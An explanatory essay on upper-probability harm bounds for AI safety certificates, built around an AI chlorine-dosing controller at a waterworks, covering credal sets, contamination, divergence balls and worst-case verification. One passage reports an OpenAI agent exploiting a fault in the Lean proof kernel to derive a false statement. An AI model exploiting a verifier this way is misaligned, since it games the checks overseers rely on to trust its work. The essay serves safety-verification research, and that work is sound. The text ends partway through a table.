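# Harm bounds over sets of probability distributions: when honest uncertainty makes them say nothing

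## What does a harm bound over a set of probability distributions claim?

A harm bound is an upper limit on the probability that a system causes some specified harm. Computing one requires a probabilistic model of the system and its surroundings, but the available evidence rarely singles out one model. Engineers can respond by keeping every model that the evidence leaves open. These models form a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions, each of which the engineers treat as possibly the true one. They then calculate the probability of harm under each distribution and report the highest, called the *upper probability* of harm, on the safety certificate.

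Suppose an AI controller decides how much chlorine a waterworks adds to drinking water, and harm means an overdose on a given day. Under the engineers' nominal model, which is their best single description of the plant, the probability of an overdose is one in a million per day, or about one overdose in 2,700 years. The acceptable limit is one in ten thousand per day, or about one in 27 years. If the engineers could be certain of the nominal model, the plant's risk would be a hundred times lower than the limit.

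### World model, safety specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests alone cannot give enough assurance for AI systems in safety-critical roles, and that these systems need a quantitative guarantee. It lists water supply among the critical infrastructure that such guarantees could help secure. A guarantee in this sense has three components.

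The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. In the formal definition, it is a function that takes the current state and the system's action and returns a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, over the next state and the next observation. At the waterworks, the state would include the water flow, the chlorine concentration and the condition of the sensors. The action is the dose, and the observation is the readings that come back. A world model that always returns one precise distribution is a special case.

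The *safety specification* formally defines which outcomes count as harm, such as a chlorine concentration above a fixed level at any time during the day. Dalrymple and colleagues also want it to encode how much risk a society accepts, which the society should ideally decide through collective deliberation.

The *verifier* is the procedure that proves a bound on the probability of violating the specification, relative to the world model. Their ranking of verifiers starts with no guarantee and ad-hoc testing. The *sound bound*, a number that the true probability of failure does not exceed, is near the top.

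*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses the same three components. It treats harm as a binary event, so any yes-or-no definition of harm will fit. Its aim is also an upper bound, because nobody knows which theory of the world is true.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty is expressed in probabilities, such as a one in five thousand chance that a certain make of sensor fails on a given day. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, has no probabilities attached. Suppose a night operator can override the controller, and there are no records from which to estimate how often she would do so or in which direction. The modeller can leave her choice open without assigning probabilities, and a proof must then hold for every choice she could make. Computer scientists call this *nondeterminism*.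 Dalrymple and colleagues suggest it for human behaviour in general because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and interpretable.

A credal set has room for both. Inside each member ordinary probabilities apply, and between the members there are none.

### Upper and lower probability

Write $H$ for harm and $C$ for the credal set. In the standard definitions, which Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) give in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, the upper and the lower probability of harm are

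$$\overline{P}(H) = \sup_{P \in C} P(H), \qquad \underline{P}(H) = \inf_{P \in C} P(H).$$

The supremum (sup) is the lowest number that no member of the set exceeds. It is usually the maximum, but it also exists when the set has no worst member, as in the set of all models that give harm a probability below 0.02. The infimum (inf) is the highest number that no member falls below. The lower probability of an event equals one minus the upper probability of its opposite, so saying that an overdose has a probability of at most 0.02 is the same as saying that a day without one has a probability of at least 0.98. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee in which each distribution represents the opinions of one member. In this comparison, the upper probability of harm is the probability given by the most worried member.

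Suppose that three models of the waterworks are left standing:

- the nominal model, which gives an overdose a probability of 0.000001 per day;
- a meter model, in which the flow meter slowly drifts, which gives 0.0001;
- a sensor model, in which deposits make the chlorine sensor read low, which gives 0.02.

The upper probability is 0.02, two hundred times the limit. An engineer who preferred to average the models with equal weights would get

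$$\frac{0.000001 + 0.0001 + 0.02}{3} \approx 0.0067,$$

a third of the upper probability and still 67 times the limit. The average depends on the weights, though. If the engineer put less than about half a percent on the sensor model and the rest on the nominal one, the average would fall below one in ten thousand and the plant would pass. The upper probability uses no weights, so nobody can lower it by choosing them. Whether that is a virtue depends on whether the engineer has any grounds for the half percent.

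Chau and colleagues, like many authors, work with convex credal sets, which contain every weighted average of their members. Adding these averages to a set does not change its harm bound, because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers averaged. For example, adding the equal-weight mixture, whose probability of harm is 0.0067, to the waterworks set would leave the upper probability at 0.02.

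With three models, the verifier only has to pick the largest of three numbers. Real cases involve ranges of parameters, so the verifier has to solve an optimisation problem. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (2022) gives a medical example in which a treatment rule has to work wherever the prevalence of one condition is below 0.1. Some parameters have single values, and others lie in an interval such as 0.2 ± 0.1. The task is to find the highest probability of an unwanted event across all combinations of values within those limits. For sequential decisions, the corresponding theory is robust Markov decision processes, an active field since the mid-2000s. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, relates it to a two-player game; one can think of an opponent who picks the least favourable model in the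 set.

The *vacuous credal set*, at the far end, contains every distribution over the outcomes that the modeller considers possible. If an overdose is one of those outcomes, some distribution in the set makes it certain, so the upper probability is one. A bound of one is *vacuous* because it would hold for any plant, and a bound close to one is nearly so. A bound is *informative* when it is low enough to separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones, and at the waterworks even 0.02 is too high for that.

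### Correct for the set, correct for the world

A reader of the certificate has to accept two claims. The first is that every distribution in the credal set $C$ gives harm a probability of at most $u$, the number on the certificate. The second is that the true distribution is in $C$. Together they imply that the true probability of harm is at most $u$. A proof establishes only the first claim, which makes the bound *sound relative to the credal set*. The bound is *sound relative to the world* if the true probability of harm is at most $u$.

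In the three-model example, the engineers might remove the sensor model before running the verifier because a crew cleans the sensor every month. The upper probability over the remaining two models, nominal and meter, is exactly one in ten thousand, so the plant passes. But if the crew has been skipping the sensor and the sensor model is the true one, the real probability of an overdose is 0.02 per day, or about one every fifty days, which is 200 times the certified ceiling. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the problem, because the proof is correct for the two models it covers.

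Keeping all three models would have avoided this particular error. It would not have helped at a plant where the true figure was 0.05.

A bound can be sound even if the set omits the true distribution, as long as some member gives harm at least as high a probability as the true distribution does. Modellers can use this by deliberately erring toward overestimating the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues include a similar requirement in their definition, that the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximate them conservatively.

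They also answer the objection that the world is too complex for any adequate model. They reply that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that a guarantee can allow for error in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step over $n$ steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is one in ten thousand per day, this bound is about 0.964 over a year, so there could be up to a 3.6 percent risk of violating the specification even if the policy provably never violates it in the model. The reply has some merit, since a regulator can challenge an assumption that is written down. But the bound $\epsilon$ is also a claim about the world, and the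 verifier cannot prove it.

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) gives a longer list of conditions. It concerns proofs that a program never violates its specification, but the list also applies to probabilistic bounds. An accepted proof guarantees that the deployed system is safe only if the verifier is sound, the underlying mathematical theory is consistent, the definitions capture what people mean by safety, and the model matches the running system. The proof establishes none of these conditions. Even the verifier can be unsound in practice. In 2026, the developers of Lean, a widely used proof-checking system, repaired several faults in its kernel, the core program that accepts or rejects proofs. An OpenAI agent had used one of these faults to derive a false statement in two different ways. Independent checkers and small kernels help against such faults. Kang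 and Kim consider the match between model and system a harder problem, because an adversary can probe the deployed system for mismatches.

Statistical methods can sometimes quantify confidence that the set contains the truth. *SafeCommit* (2026), a method for AI agents that act on stored memories, certifies an action when it is safe in every world that the method retains. A certified action can be unsafe only if the true world is not among them, and calibration keeps the probability of that below a chosen level. The guarantee includes a separate term for the chance that the true world was never among the candidates, which calibration cannot reduce. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) build a confidence set around the transition probabilities that they estimate from an agent's logs. The set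 contains the true probabilities with a confidence that the engineer chooses in advance, provided that the engineer has listed every outcome an action can have. That list comes from knowledge of the tools, not from the logs.

### What an upper probability of 0.9 reports

Suppose someone at the waterworks points out that the supplier may have begun delivering chlorine at several times the usual strength. If so, the controller would overdose the water on nine days out of ten. Nobody has tested the deliveries, so the engineers have no grounds for excluding this possibility. They add a model of it to the set, and the upper probability of harm rises from 0.02 to 0.9.

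Nothing has happened to the water. Someone who read the 0.9 as a forecast would expect 27 overdoses in thirty days. The engineers' evidence is equally compatible with that rate and with the nominal model's one overdose in 2,700 years, so the lower probability is still one in a million. An upper probability of 0.9 means that a model giving 0.9 remains in the set, and it would remain there even if the supplier had never changed anything.

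Levi, the philosopher who named credal sets, thought that the engineers may be right to refuse to settle on a figure in between. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes, he attributes such a refusal to "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant a definite number.

### Adding models

If a credal set $C$ lies inside a larger set $C'$, any distribution in $C$ is also in $C'$, so enlarging the set can never lose the truth and may capture it. The supremum over $C'$ also runs over everything in $C$ and more besides, so the bound can stay where it was or rise, but it cannot fall. At the waterworks, with a true probability of 0.02, this gives:

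| Models in the set | Upper probability of an overdose per day | Within the limit? | True of the plant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.000001 | yes | no |
| Nominal, meter | 0.0001 | yes | no |
| Nominal, meter, sensor | 0.02 | no | yes |
| The same three and strong chlorine | 0.9 | no | yes |
| All distributions | 1 | no | yes |

No row has a yes in both columns, and none could, because a plant with a true probability of 0.02 should fail. But if the engineers had the same evidence at a plant where the nominal model was true, they would draw up the same sets. Every bound in the table would then be correct, yet the plant would still fail under the last three, despite being well within the limit.

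Putting too much in the set is a safer mistake than leaving something out. Baheri and Wei note that adding outcomes to the list of what an action can lead to is always safe and only loosens the certificate, while omitting a possible outcome breaks the guarantee. A cautious engineer will therefore add outcomes. An *honest* credal set includes every distribution that the evidence and defensible assumptions don't rule out, so it has to keep the sensor model until somebody finds a good reason to drop it. The waterworks cannot pass as long as that model stays in the set.

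## Why does a wider set push the bound towards one?

The waterworks doesn't pass because the sensor model gives an overdose a higher probability than the other models do. If the engineers added a fourth model with different assumptions about pump wear and an overdose probability of 0.001, the bound would stay at 0.02. Adding distributions to the set never lowers the bound, and raises it only if one of them gives harm a probability above the old bound. Uncertainty that has no bearing on harm therefore doesn't raise the bound. For example, the engineers could leave the plant's electricity consumption completely open, provided that no model of it gave an overdose a probability above 0.02.

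### When the bound reaches one

The upper probability of harm is one if some distribution in the set gives harm a probability of one, or if distributions in the set give it probabilities arbitrarily close to one. For example, the upper probability of an overdose is one over the set of all models that give it a probability below one, because for any number below one, some model in the set gives an overdose a higher probability.

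"Close" has an exact meaning here. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

$$d(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

If $Q$ makes harm certain, the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to harm differ by $1 - P(H)$, so $Q$ is at least that far from $P$. When $P(H)$ is positive, conditioning $P$ on harm gives a distribution at exactly that distance. The upper probability of harm is therefore one minus the distance from the credal set to the nearest distribution that makes harm certain.

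A set of two models can have a vacuous bound if one of them makes an overdose certain. The vacuous credal set contains every model, including that one, but the others don't raise the bound.

### One percent of doubt

Engineers who have listed every failure they can think of still know that the list may be incomplete. Statisticians often allow for this by *contamination*: they keep the nominal distribution $P_0$ with weight $1-\epsilon$ and give the remaining weight to an arbitrary distribution $Q$. The credal set is then

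$$C_\epsilon = \{(1-\epsilon)P_0 + \epsilon Q : Q \text{ any distribution}\}.$$

*Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) is motivated by robust statistics, where small departures from an assumed distribution can substantially change the conclusions drawn from data. A cautious statistician wants methods that still work if the assumed distribution is only approximately right.

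A member of this set gives harm the probability $(1-\epsilon)P_0(H) + \epsilon Q(H)$. Since $Q$ can be anything, the worst case has $Q(H) = 1$, and

$$\overline{P}(H) = (1-\epsilon)P_0(H) + \epsilon.$$

At the waterworks, with a nominal probability of one in a million and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is $0.00000099 + 0.01 = 0.01000099$. This is a hundred times the acceptable limit, and only about one part in ten thousand of it comes from the nominal model. If the engineers improved the controller until the nominal probability was one in a billion, the bound would still be 0.01 to eight decimal places, whereas halving $\epsilon$ would roughly halve the bound.

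Contamination also hides differences between designs. The meter model gives an overdose a probability of 0.0001, a hundred times the nominal figure. With one percent contamination, its bound is 0.010099, only about one percent above the nominal model's bound. A buyer comparing two controllers by these bounds would hardly notice that one was a hundred times safer than the other.

The formula extends to any quantity that depends on the outcome. *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains* (2016) gives the contaminated upper expectation as $1-\epsilon$ times the original upper expectation plus $\epsilon$ times the quantity's largest possible value. For harm, the quantity is one if harm occurs and zero otherwise. The starting point can be a credal set. If the three-model set, whose upper probability of harm is 0.02, is contaminated by one percent,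 the upper probability becomes $0.99 \times 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.0298$.

A verifier can find the worst case by checking the corners of the set. As *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) explains, when there are finitely many outcomes, each corner puts the whole contamination on a single one. At the waterworks the worst corner is a plant that follows the nominal model with weight 0.99 and otherwise overdoses for certain. Nobody there has described a fault that would do this. If the contamination could come only from the sensor model, the bound would be

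$$0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.01 \times 0.02 \approx 0.0002,$$

fifty times lower, though still twice the limit. Most of the 0.01 thus comes from letting $Q$ be anything at all. But an engineer who restricts $Q$ is claiming to know what an unlisted failure would look like.

### The shape of the set

Another way to define a set without listing its members is to choose a distance measure and include every distribution within a given radius of the nominal one. This set is called a *ball*, and its bound depends on both the distance measure and the radius.

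In a total variation ball of radius 0.01, every event's probability is within 0.01 of its nominal value. The worst distribution in the ball moves 0.01 of probability from safe days to overdoses, so the bound is 0.010001. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that makes this kind of shift in models with many outcomes. It adds as much probability as the radius allows to the worst outcome and takes the same amount from the best ones.

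*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that the contamination set is also a ball, with distance defined as the largest fraction of its nominal probability that any event loses. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a day without an overdose can lose one percent of its probability, and all of it can go to overdoses. The contamination set and the total variation ball have almost the same upper probability of harm, but their lower probabilities differ. The total variation ball includes a distribution under which the plant never overdoses, while in the contamination set an overdose keeps at least 99 percent of its nominal probability.

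The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* compares probabilities by their ratio. Taken from a candidate $Q$ to the nominal model $P_0$, it is

$$D(Q\,\|\,P_0) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P_0(x)},$$

the average under $Q$ of the logarithm of the ratio. With the natural logarithm its unit is the nat. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, show why the bound over such a ball is easy to compute. Given any candidate, they average its ratio to the nominal model separately over the outcomes that count as harm and over those that do not. The averaged candidate gives harm the same probability, and its divergence is no larger. The other details of the model therefore drop out, and the bound depends only on the nominal probability of harm, $p$. For radius $\rho$ it is the largest $q$ that satisfies

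$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le \rho.$$

With $p$ at one in a million and a radius of 0.1 nats, the solution is about 0.0119. (At $q = 0.0119$ the two terms are about 0.1117 and −0.0118, which sum to 0.0998.) Aigner-Horev and colleagues also derive the approximation $\rho/\ln(1/p)$ for very rare events. Here it gives 0.0072, about 40 percent too low, because one in a million is not rare enough for the approximation to be accurate.

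The overdose bound is thus close to 0.01 in both the total variation ball of radius 0.01 and the Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.1. The two balls give quite different bounds for other events. The table also includes the chi-squared divergence, which is half the nominal average of $(Q/P_0 - 1)^2$. For a chi-squared ball, Aigner-Horev and colleagues give the closed-form bound $p + \sqrt{2\rho p(1-p)}$, capped at one.

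| Nominal probability of the event | Contamination, 0.01 | Total variation, 0.01 | Kullback–Leibler, 0.1 | Chi-squared, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.505 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| One in a million | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0119 | 0.00045 |
| One in a billion | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0068 | 0.000014 |
| Zero | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

For an event that happens every other day, the Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared balls give the same bound to two decimal places, but for an overdose at one in a million their bounds differ by a factor of about 27. Engineers who set the radius by watching how much ordinary events vary would learn almost nothing about which ball to use for overdoses. Yet at one in a billion, the plant passes with the chi-squared ball and fails with the Kullback–Leibler ball.

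In the Kullback–Leibler ball, making the nominal risk a thousand times smaller lowers the bound only from 0.0119 to 0.0068. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) reports Hu and Hong's result that a risk stays below a limit throughout a Kullback–Leibler ball exactly when the nominal risk is below a stricter limit. For a radius of 0.1 and a limit of one in ten thousand, the equation above puts the stricter limit below $10^{-438}$, which no realistic improvement to the nominal model would reach.

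The zeros in the last row are a more serious problem. If the nominal model assigns harm a probability of zero and a candidate assigns it any positive probability, the ratio and the divergence are both infinite, so no ball of finite radius contains the candidate. If the engineers built the nominal model directly from ten years of logs that contain no overdose, a Kullback–Leibler ball around it would give a bound of zero, whether the radius was 0.1 nats or a million. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) proves a version of this for a planning method that combines the divergence with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between outcomes. Every distribution in that method's set is confined to the scenarios already in the data, however small the weight on the divergence.

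Total variation and contamination balls have no such gap, and both leave the bound at 0.01. An engineer who wants a Kullback–Leibler ball to represent uncertainty honestly must give every harm the evidence doesn't rule out a positive probability in the nominal model, and the bound will depend on that probability. If it is one in a million, the ball includes a distribution under which harm is certain once its radius reaches $\ln 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 13.8 nats.

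The bound also depends on the order of the two distributions in the divergence. If the divergence is taken from the nominal model to the candidate instead, a radius of 0.1 nats gives a bound of about 0.095, whether the nominal probability is one in a million or zero.

### A hundred days

All these figures are for a single day, while a plant runs for years. The rule that Dalrymple and colleagues offer for a world model with errors, safety of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ over $n$ steps, did modest damage when $\epsilon$ was one in ten thousand. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and one step per day, the bound on harm is

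$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

after a hundred days and about 0.99996 after a thousand. It passes one half on day 69.

Multiplying the daily figures requires that the chance the model fails today, given that it was right on every earlier day, is at most $\epsilon$. It is not enough for each day's chance of failure, taken on its own, to be at most 0.01. For example, if the model fails on exactly one day out of a hundred, and each day is equally likely to be the one, then every day has a failure probability of 0.01, but a failure within the hundred days is certain.

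The same growth appears when the model is slightly inaccurate at every step instead of occasionally wrong. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) compares systems whose next-step probabilities match to within $\epsilon$. Over $k$ steps, the probabilities they assign to any set of observable histories can differ by at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$. If each step is a day, a small ball around the daily probabilities therefore allows a large ball around the probabilities of year-long histories.

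The engineers might instead mean by one percent of doubt that the nominal model is either right for the whole run or wrong from the start, with a weight of 0.01 on its being wrong. The contamination formula then applies once, to the whole run. The nominal probability of at least one overdose in a hundred days is about 0.0001, so the bound is $0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \approx 0.0101$.

| Days | Bound on at least one overdose, doubt recurs daily | Bound on at least one overdose, one doubt about the whole run |
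|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.010 |
| 365 | 0.97 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.99996 | 0.011 |

The two readings give the same bound for any single day, because a contamination of the whole run can also make an overdose certain on that day. A certificate that gives only a daily bound therefore does not determine the risk over a year.

One possible explanation for the growth in the middle column is that the opponent can change the model from day to day. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) calls uncertainty *static* if the opponent fixes one choice from the start and *dynamic* if it can choose again each time the system visits a state. Switching can do extra damage, as an example from Grand-Clément shows. A system with two states earns a reward whenever it stays in the state it is in. One model always sends it to the first state,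 and the other always sends it to the second. An opponent who alternates between the models keeps the system moving, so it never earns anything, but it earns something under any fixed choice, including a mixture of the two models.

Suilen and colleagues point out, though, that the worst-case value is the same for static and dynamic opponents if the choice for one state and action never restricts the choice for another. The waterworks meets this condition when the doubt recurs. If a plant has a one percent chance of an overdose every day, the chance of at least one overdose in a hundred days is 0.63, even if the same model holds throughout. The two columns differ because one applies the one percent to each day and the other applies it to the whole run.

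The right-hand column also looks too reassuring if overdoses can happen repeatedly. Applying the contaminated expectation formula to the number of overdoses in a hundred days, which can be at most 100, gives an upper expectation of $0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 100 \approx 1$. With daily doubt the upper expectation is also about one. Under the single doubt, the worst case is a one percent chance of a plant that overdoses every day, whereas under the daily doubt the overdoses are scattered over most runs. The single doubt therefore gives a much lower bound on the probability of at least one overdose, but about the same bound on the expected number, which matters if every overdose injures more people.

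Which reading is right depends on where the doubt comes from. A wrong chemical equation or a sensor miscalibrated at installation is there from the first day or not at all, so a single weight is appropriate. To use only a single weight, the engineers also have to defend the claim that nothing can make a correct model wrong during the run. An unannounced change of supplier, a software update or wear that the model does not cover could each do so.

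Each morning's delivery brings a new chance of error, and so does each night on which an operator may intervene. The surroundings can also change in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people might drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once used to them, so a safety record from the first million miles would no longer apply. They expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations and advise assuming that conditions will shift. If they do, at least part of the doubt recurs.

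Most plants will have both kinds. For example, an error present from the start might have a weight of 0.01, and a correct model might have a further chance of one in 100,000 per day of becoming wrong. With the nominal risk included, the bound is then about 0.011 after 100 days, almost all of it from the initial doubt. After 10,000 days, or 27 years, it is about 0.11, most of it from the daily risks.

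## What can still be proved when every distribution is allowed?

If the engineers raise the contamination weight from one percent to one hundred, the nominal model no longer has any effect, and the credal set becomes vacuous, which means it contains every distribution over the possible outcomes. A weight of one percent was already enough to put the waterworks a hundred times over its limit. Even with the vacuous set, though, the engineers can still prove that the probability of harm is zero if none of the possible outcomes is harmful.

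### Zero or one

Call the list $B$. The vacuous set relative to $B$, as defined by de Cooman and Zaffalon in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, contains every distribution $P$ with $P(B) = 1$. Its corners are the distributions that put all their probability on a single outcome. An expected value is an average, so it cannot lie outside the range of the values averaged, and the corners reach both ends of that range. For any quantity $f$ that depends on the outcome, the lower and upper expectations are therefore

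$$\underline{E}(f) = \min_{x \in B} f(x), \qquad \overline{E}(f) = \max_{x \in B} f(x).$$

For harm, let $f$ be one for harmful outcomes and zero for all others. The upper probability of harm is then one if $B$ contains at least one harmful outcome and zero if it contains none. An overdose that requires ten simultaneous faults therefore makes the upper probability one, just as an overdose that happens every week does. *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) describes the vacuous model as a representation of complete ignorance, and the only information left in the model is which outcomes are in $B$.

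The list of possible outcomes can be enough to rule out harm. Suppose the dosing pump can deliver at most 200 grams of chlorine per hour, and at least 100 cubic metres of water flow past it each hour. The pump then adds at most 2 milligrams per litre. If the incoming water contains no chlorine, the two mix evenly and harm means more than 5 milligrams per litre, then no outcome on the list is harmful, so the upper probability of an overdose is zero even if the controller is malicious. With a pump four times as large, the concentration could reach 8 milligrams per litre, and the upper probability would be one.

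This calculation no longer involves probability, because the verifier only has to find out whether the plant can reach a harmful state. Computer scientists call this worst-case verification. The verifier can start with the states that the plant might be in now, add every state that one more step could lead to, and repeat until no new ones appear. If the final collection contains no harmful state, the bound is zero however long the plant runs. By contrast, one percent of daily doubt gave a bound of 0.99996 after a thousand days.

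Even when the bound on the probability of harm is one, we can still bound the severity of the harm over the vacuous set. With the larger pump, the upper expectation of the concentration is 8 milligrams per litre, which is also the highest concentration possible. That bound is worth certifying if people would be seriously injured only at 80.

### Demonic choice

Researchers in program verification also arrived at this calculation. In the 1970s Edsger Dijkstra designed a programming language with nondeterministic, or open, choices. Dexter Kozen later replaced the open choices with random ones that have known probabilities. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan, with colleagues, then combined both kinds in one language.

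McIver and Morgan (2020), in *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs*, explain how to calculate the probability that such a program ends well. The calculation runs backwards. It gives each good final state the value one and each bad one the value zero, and then works out the value $v$ of each earlier step. If the program runs $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise, the value is a weighted average. If the choice is open, the value is the minimum:

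$$v_{\text{random}} = p\,v_A + (1-p)\,v_B, \qquad v_{\text{open}} = \min(v_A, v_B).$$

McIver and Morgan call the open choice *demonic*, because one can imagine a demon who always makes the outcome as bad as possible. The result is the minimum probability of a good ending that the program guarantees, whatever choice is made.

The demon's minimum is a lower expectation over a vacuous set. Suppose the demon may also choose at random and takes option $i$, whose value is $v_i$, with probability $q_i$. The average $\sum_i q_i v_i$ is at least as large as the smallest $v_i$, and the demon can reach the smallest by always taking the worst option. Hence

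$$\inf_q \sum_i q_i v_i = \min_i v_i,$$

where $q$ ranges over every distribution on the options. For the purpose of a bound, leaving a choice open and allowing every distribution over it are the same thing.

In *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination*, McIver, Morgan and colleagues (2017) describe a program with both kinds of choice as a function from states to sets of distributions, the same form that Dalrymple and colleagues give to a world model. McIver and colleagues note that this is essentially a *Markov decision process*, a model in which each state offers several actions and each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. In ordinary planning, a controller chooses the actions to try to do well, but in a safety proof for a controller that engineers have already built, the actions represent whatever the modeller has left open.

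A harm bound needs the maximum instead of the minimum. The maximising version is called *angelic* because the final quantity is usually something desirable. The name is misleading when that quantity is harm, but the angelic calculation is still the one that gives the number for the certificate. *J-P* (2024), a technical report on probabilistic programs, proves that both the maximising and minimising versions are sound with respect to Markov decision processes.

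### What the operator can see

The order of the choices can change the bound. In an example from McIver and Morgan, one coin lands heads with probability $p$, and a demon sets a second coin to try to prevent a match. If the demon moves second, it sees the first coin and chooses the opposite face, so the guaranteed probability of a match is zero. If it moves first, its best choice is the face on which the first coin is less likely to land, so the guarantee is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$.

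At the waterworks, suppose that one of ten drums contains chlorine strong enough to cause an overdose. Each drum is equally likely to be the strong one, and the operator connects one of them. If she cannot tell them apart, the probability of an overdose is 0.1 whichever she picks. If she can, the worst case is that she picks the strong one every time, and the bound is one. In general, let $h(a,y)$ be the probability of harm when the operator chooses $a$ and the unknown state is $y$. Then

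$$\max_a \sum_y p(y)\,h(a,y) \;\le\; \sum_y p(y)\,\max_a h(a,y),$$

with the uninformed operator on the left and the informed one on the right. Assuming that she sees everything is always safe, but here it makes the bound ten times higher. Engineers who want to certify 0.1 need evidence that she cannot tell, such as identical sealed drums.

The same gap can appear without an operator. Suppose a fixed pipe runs to one of ten positions in the store, nobody knows which, and the delivery crew places the drums at random. The probability of an overdose is 0.1 wherever the pipe is. But a modeller might write a program with one branch for each of the ten places where the strong drum could stand, and leave the pipe's position open separately in each branch. The demon could then move the pipe to the strong drum in every branch, and the bound would be one.

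Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, show that this is an easy mistake to make. Their small programming language has one command that flips a fair coin and another that draws from an urn whose contents are unknown. The usual rules for rewriting programs can turn a program with one shared draw from the urn into one with two separate draws, although the two programs describe different sets of distributions. To prevent this, they name each draw, and draws with the same name refer to the same unknown. They prove that when programs are combined, the resulting set of distributions lies inside the set given by the leading earlier method. The upper probability of harm is therefore never higher than under that method, and in the pipe example naming the draws avoids a vacuous bound.

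### A known failure rate and an unknown operator

Now suppose the plant has a mechanical limiter, which shuts the dosing valve when the chlorine sensor reads too high. The limiter prevents an overdose unless the sensor fails, which happens with a known probability of one in a million per day. The engineers know nothing about the operator, who may be careful, drunk or malicious, so they allow every distribution over what she might do.

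The *marginal extension theorem*, a special case of a result by the statistician Peter Walley, shows how to combine the two kinds of uncertainty. It takes the worst case over the open part separately for each state of the known part, and then averages the results using the known probabilities. De Cooman and Zaffalon state it for lower expectations. For the upper probability of harm, with $p$ as the sensor's failure probability, it becomes

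$$\overline{P}(H) = (1-p)\,\overline{P}(H \mid \text{sensor works}) + p\,\overline{P}(H \mid \text{sensor fails}).$$

As long as the sensor works, nothing the operator does can cause an overdose, so the first upper probability is zero. When it fails, she might cause one, so the second is one. The bound is

$$0.999999 \times 0 + 0.000001 \times 1 = 0.000001.$$

The plant passes with a hundredfold margin, whatever the operator does. If she can override the limiter, though, she might cause an overdose in either state, and the bound is

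$$0.999999 \times 1 + 0.000001 \times 1 = 1.$$

There are cases in between. Suppose the override needs a key, and the manager issues it at random on one day in a thousand. An overdose is then possible only if the key has been issued or the sensor has failed, which has a probability of at most 0.001001. This bound is about ten times the limit, almost entirely because of the key, so the plant fails. To pass, the manager would have to issue the key on no more than about one day in 10,100, or roughly once every 28 years.

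In all these cases, the upper probability of harm is the known probability that chance brings the plant into a state from which some available choice leads to harm. A vacuous set for one part of the model therefore need not give a vacuous bound for the whole. Total ignorance about the operator left the bound at 0.000001, while one percent of contamination raised it to 0.01. Contamination had the larger effect because its arbitrary distribution could put probability directly on overdoses, while the operator can only do what the limiter allows.

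The engineers might therefore achieve more by removing the override than by studying the operator. But an operator who cannot override the limiter cannot raise the dose in an emergency, such as after sewage leaks into the supply. A safety specification that counts only overdoses would not include that loss.

The bound of one in a million also requires the sensor's failure rate to stay the same whatever the operator does. Suppose she is responsible for cleaning the sensor, and a dirty sensor fails with a probability of 0.02 per day. She could skip the cleaning, so the bound rises to 0.02. A failure rate that the engineers measured under a diligent crew doesn't hold for every behaviour the proof is supposed to cover.

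### Possible behaviours and possible worlds

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest leaving human behaviour open in general, and would give each person in the world model a set of possible behaviours, some of which may involve chance. The set could leave out some behaviours, such as an operator bringing her own pump, but the engineers would then have to defend that omission.

Checking every behaviour is hard when there are many. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, suggests training AI systems to search for the worst way to settle the open choices. Such a search may miss the worst case and so underestimate the highest probability of harm. The plan therefore puts adversarial search two levels below a sound bound in its ranking of verifiers.

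Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models, by how much safety each kind would give if somebody built it successfully:

| Level | World model | A possible version at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
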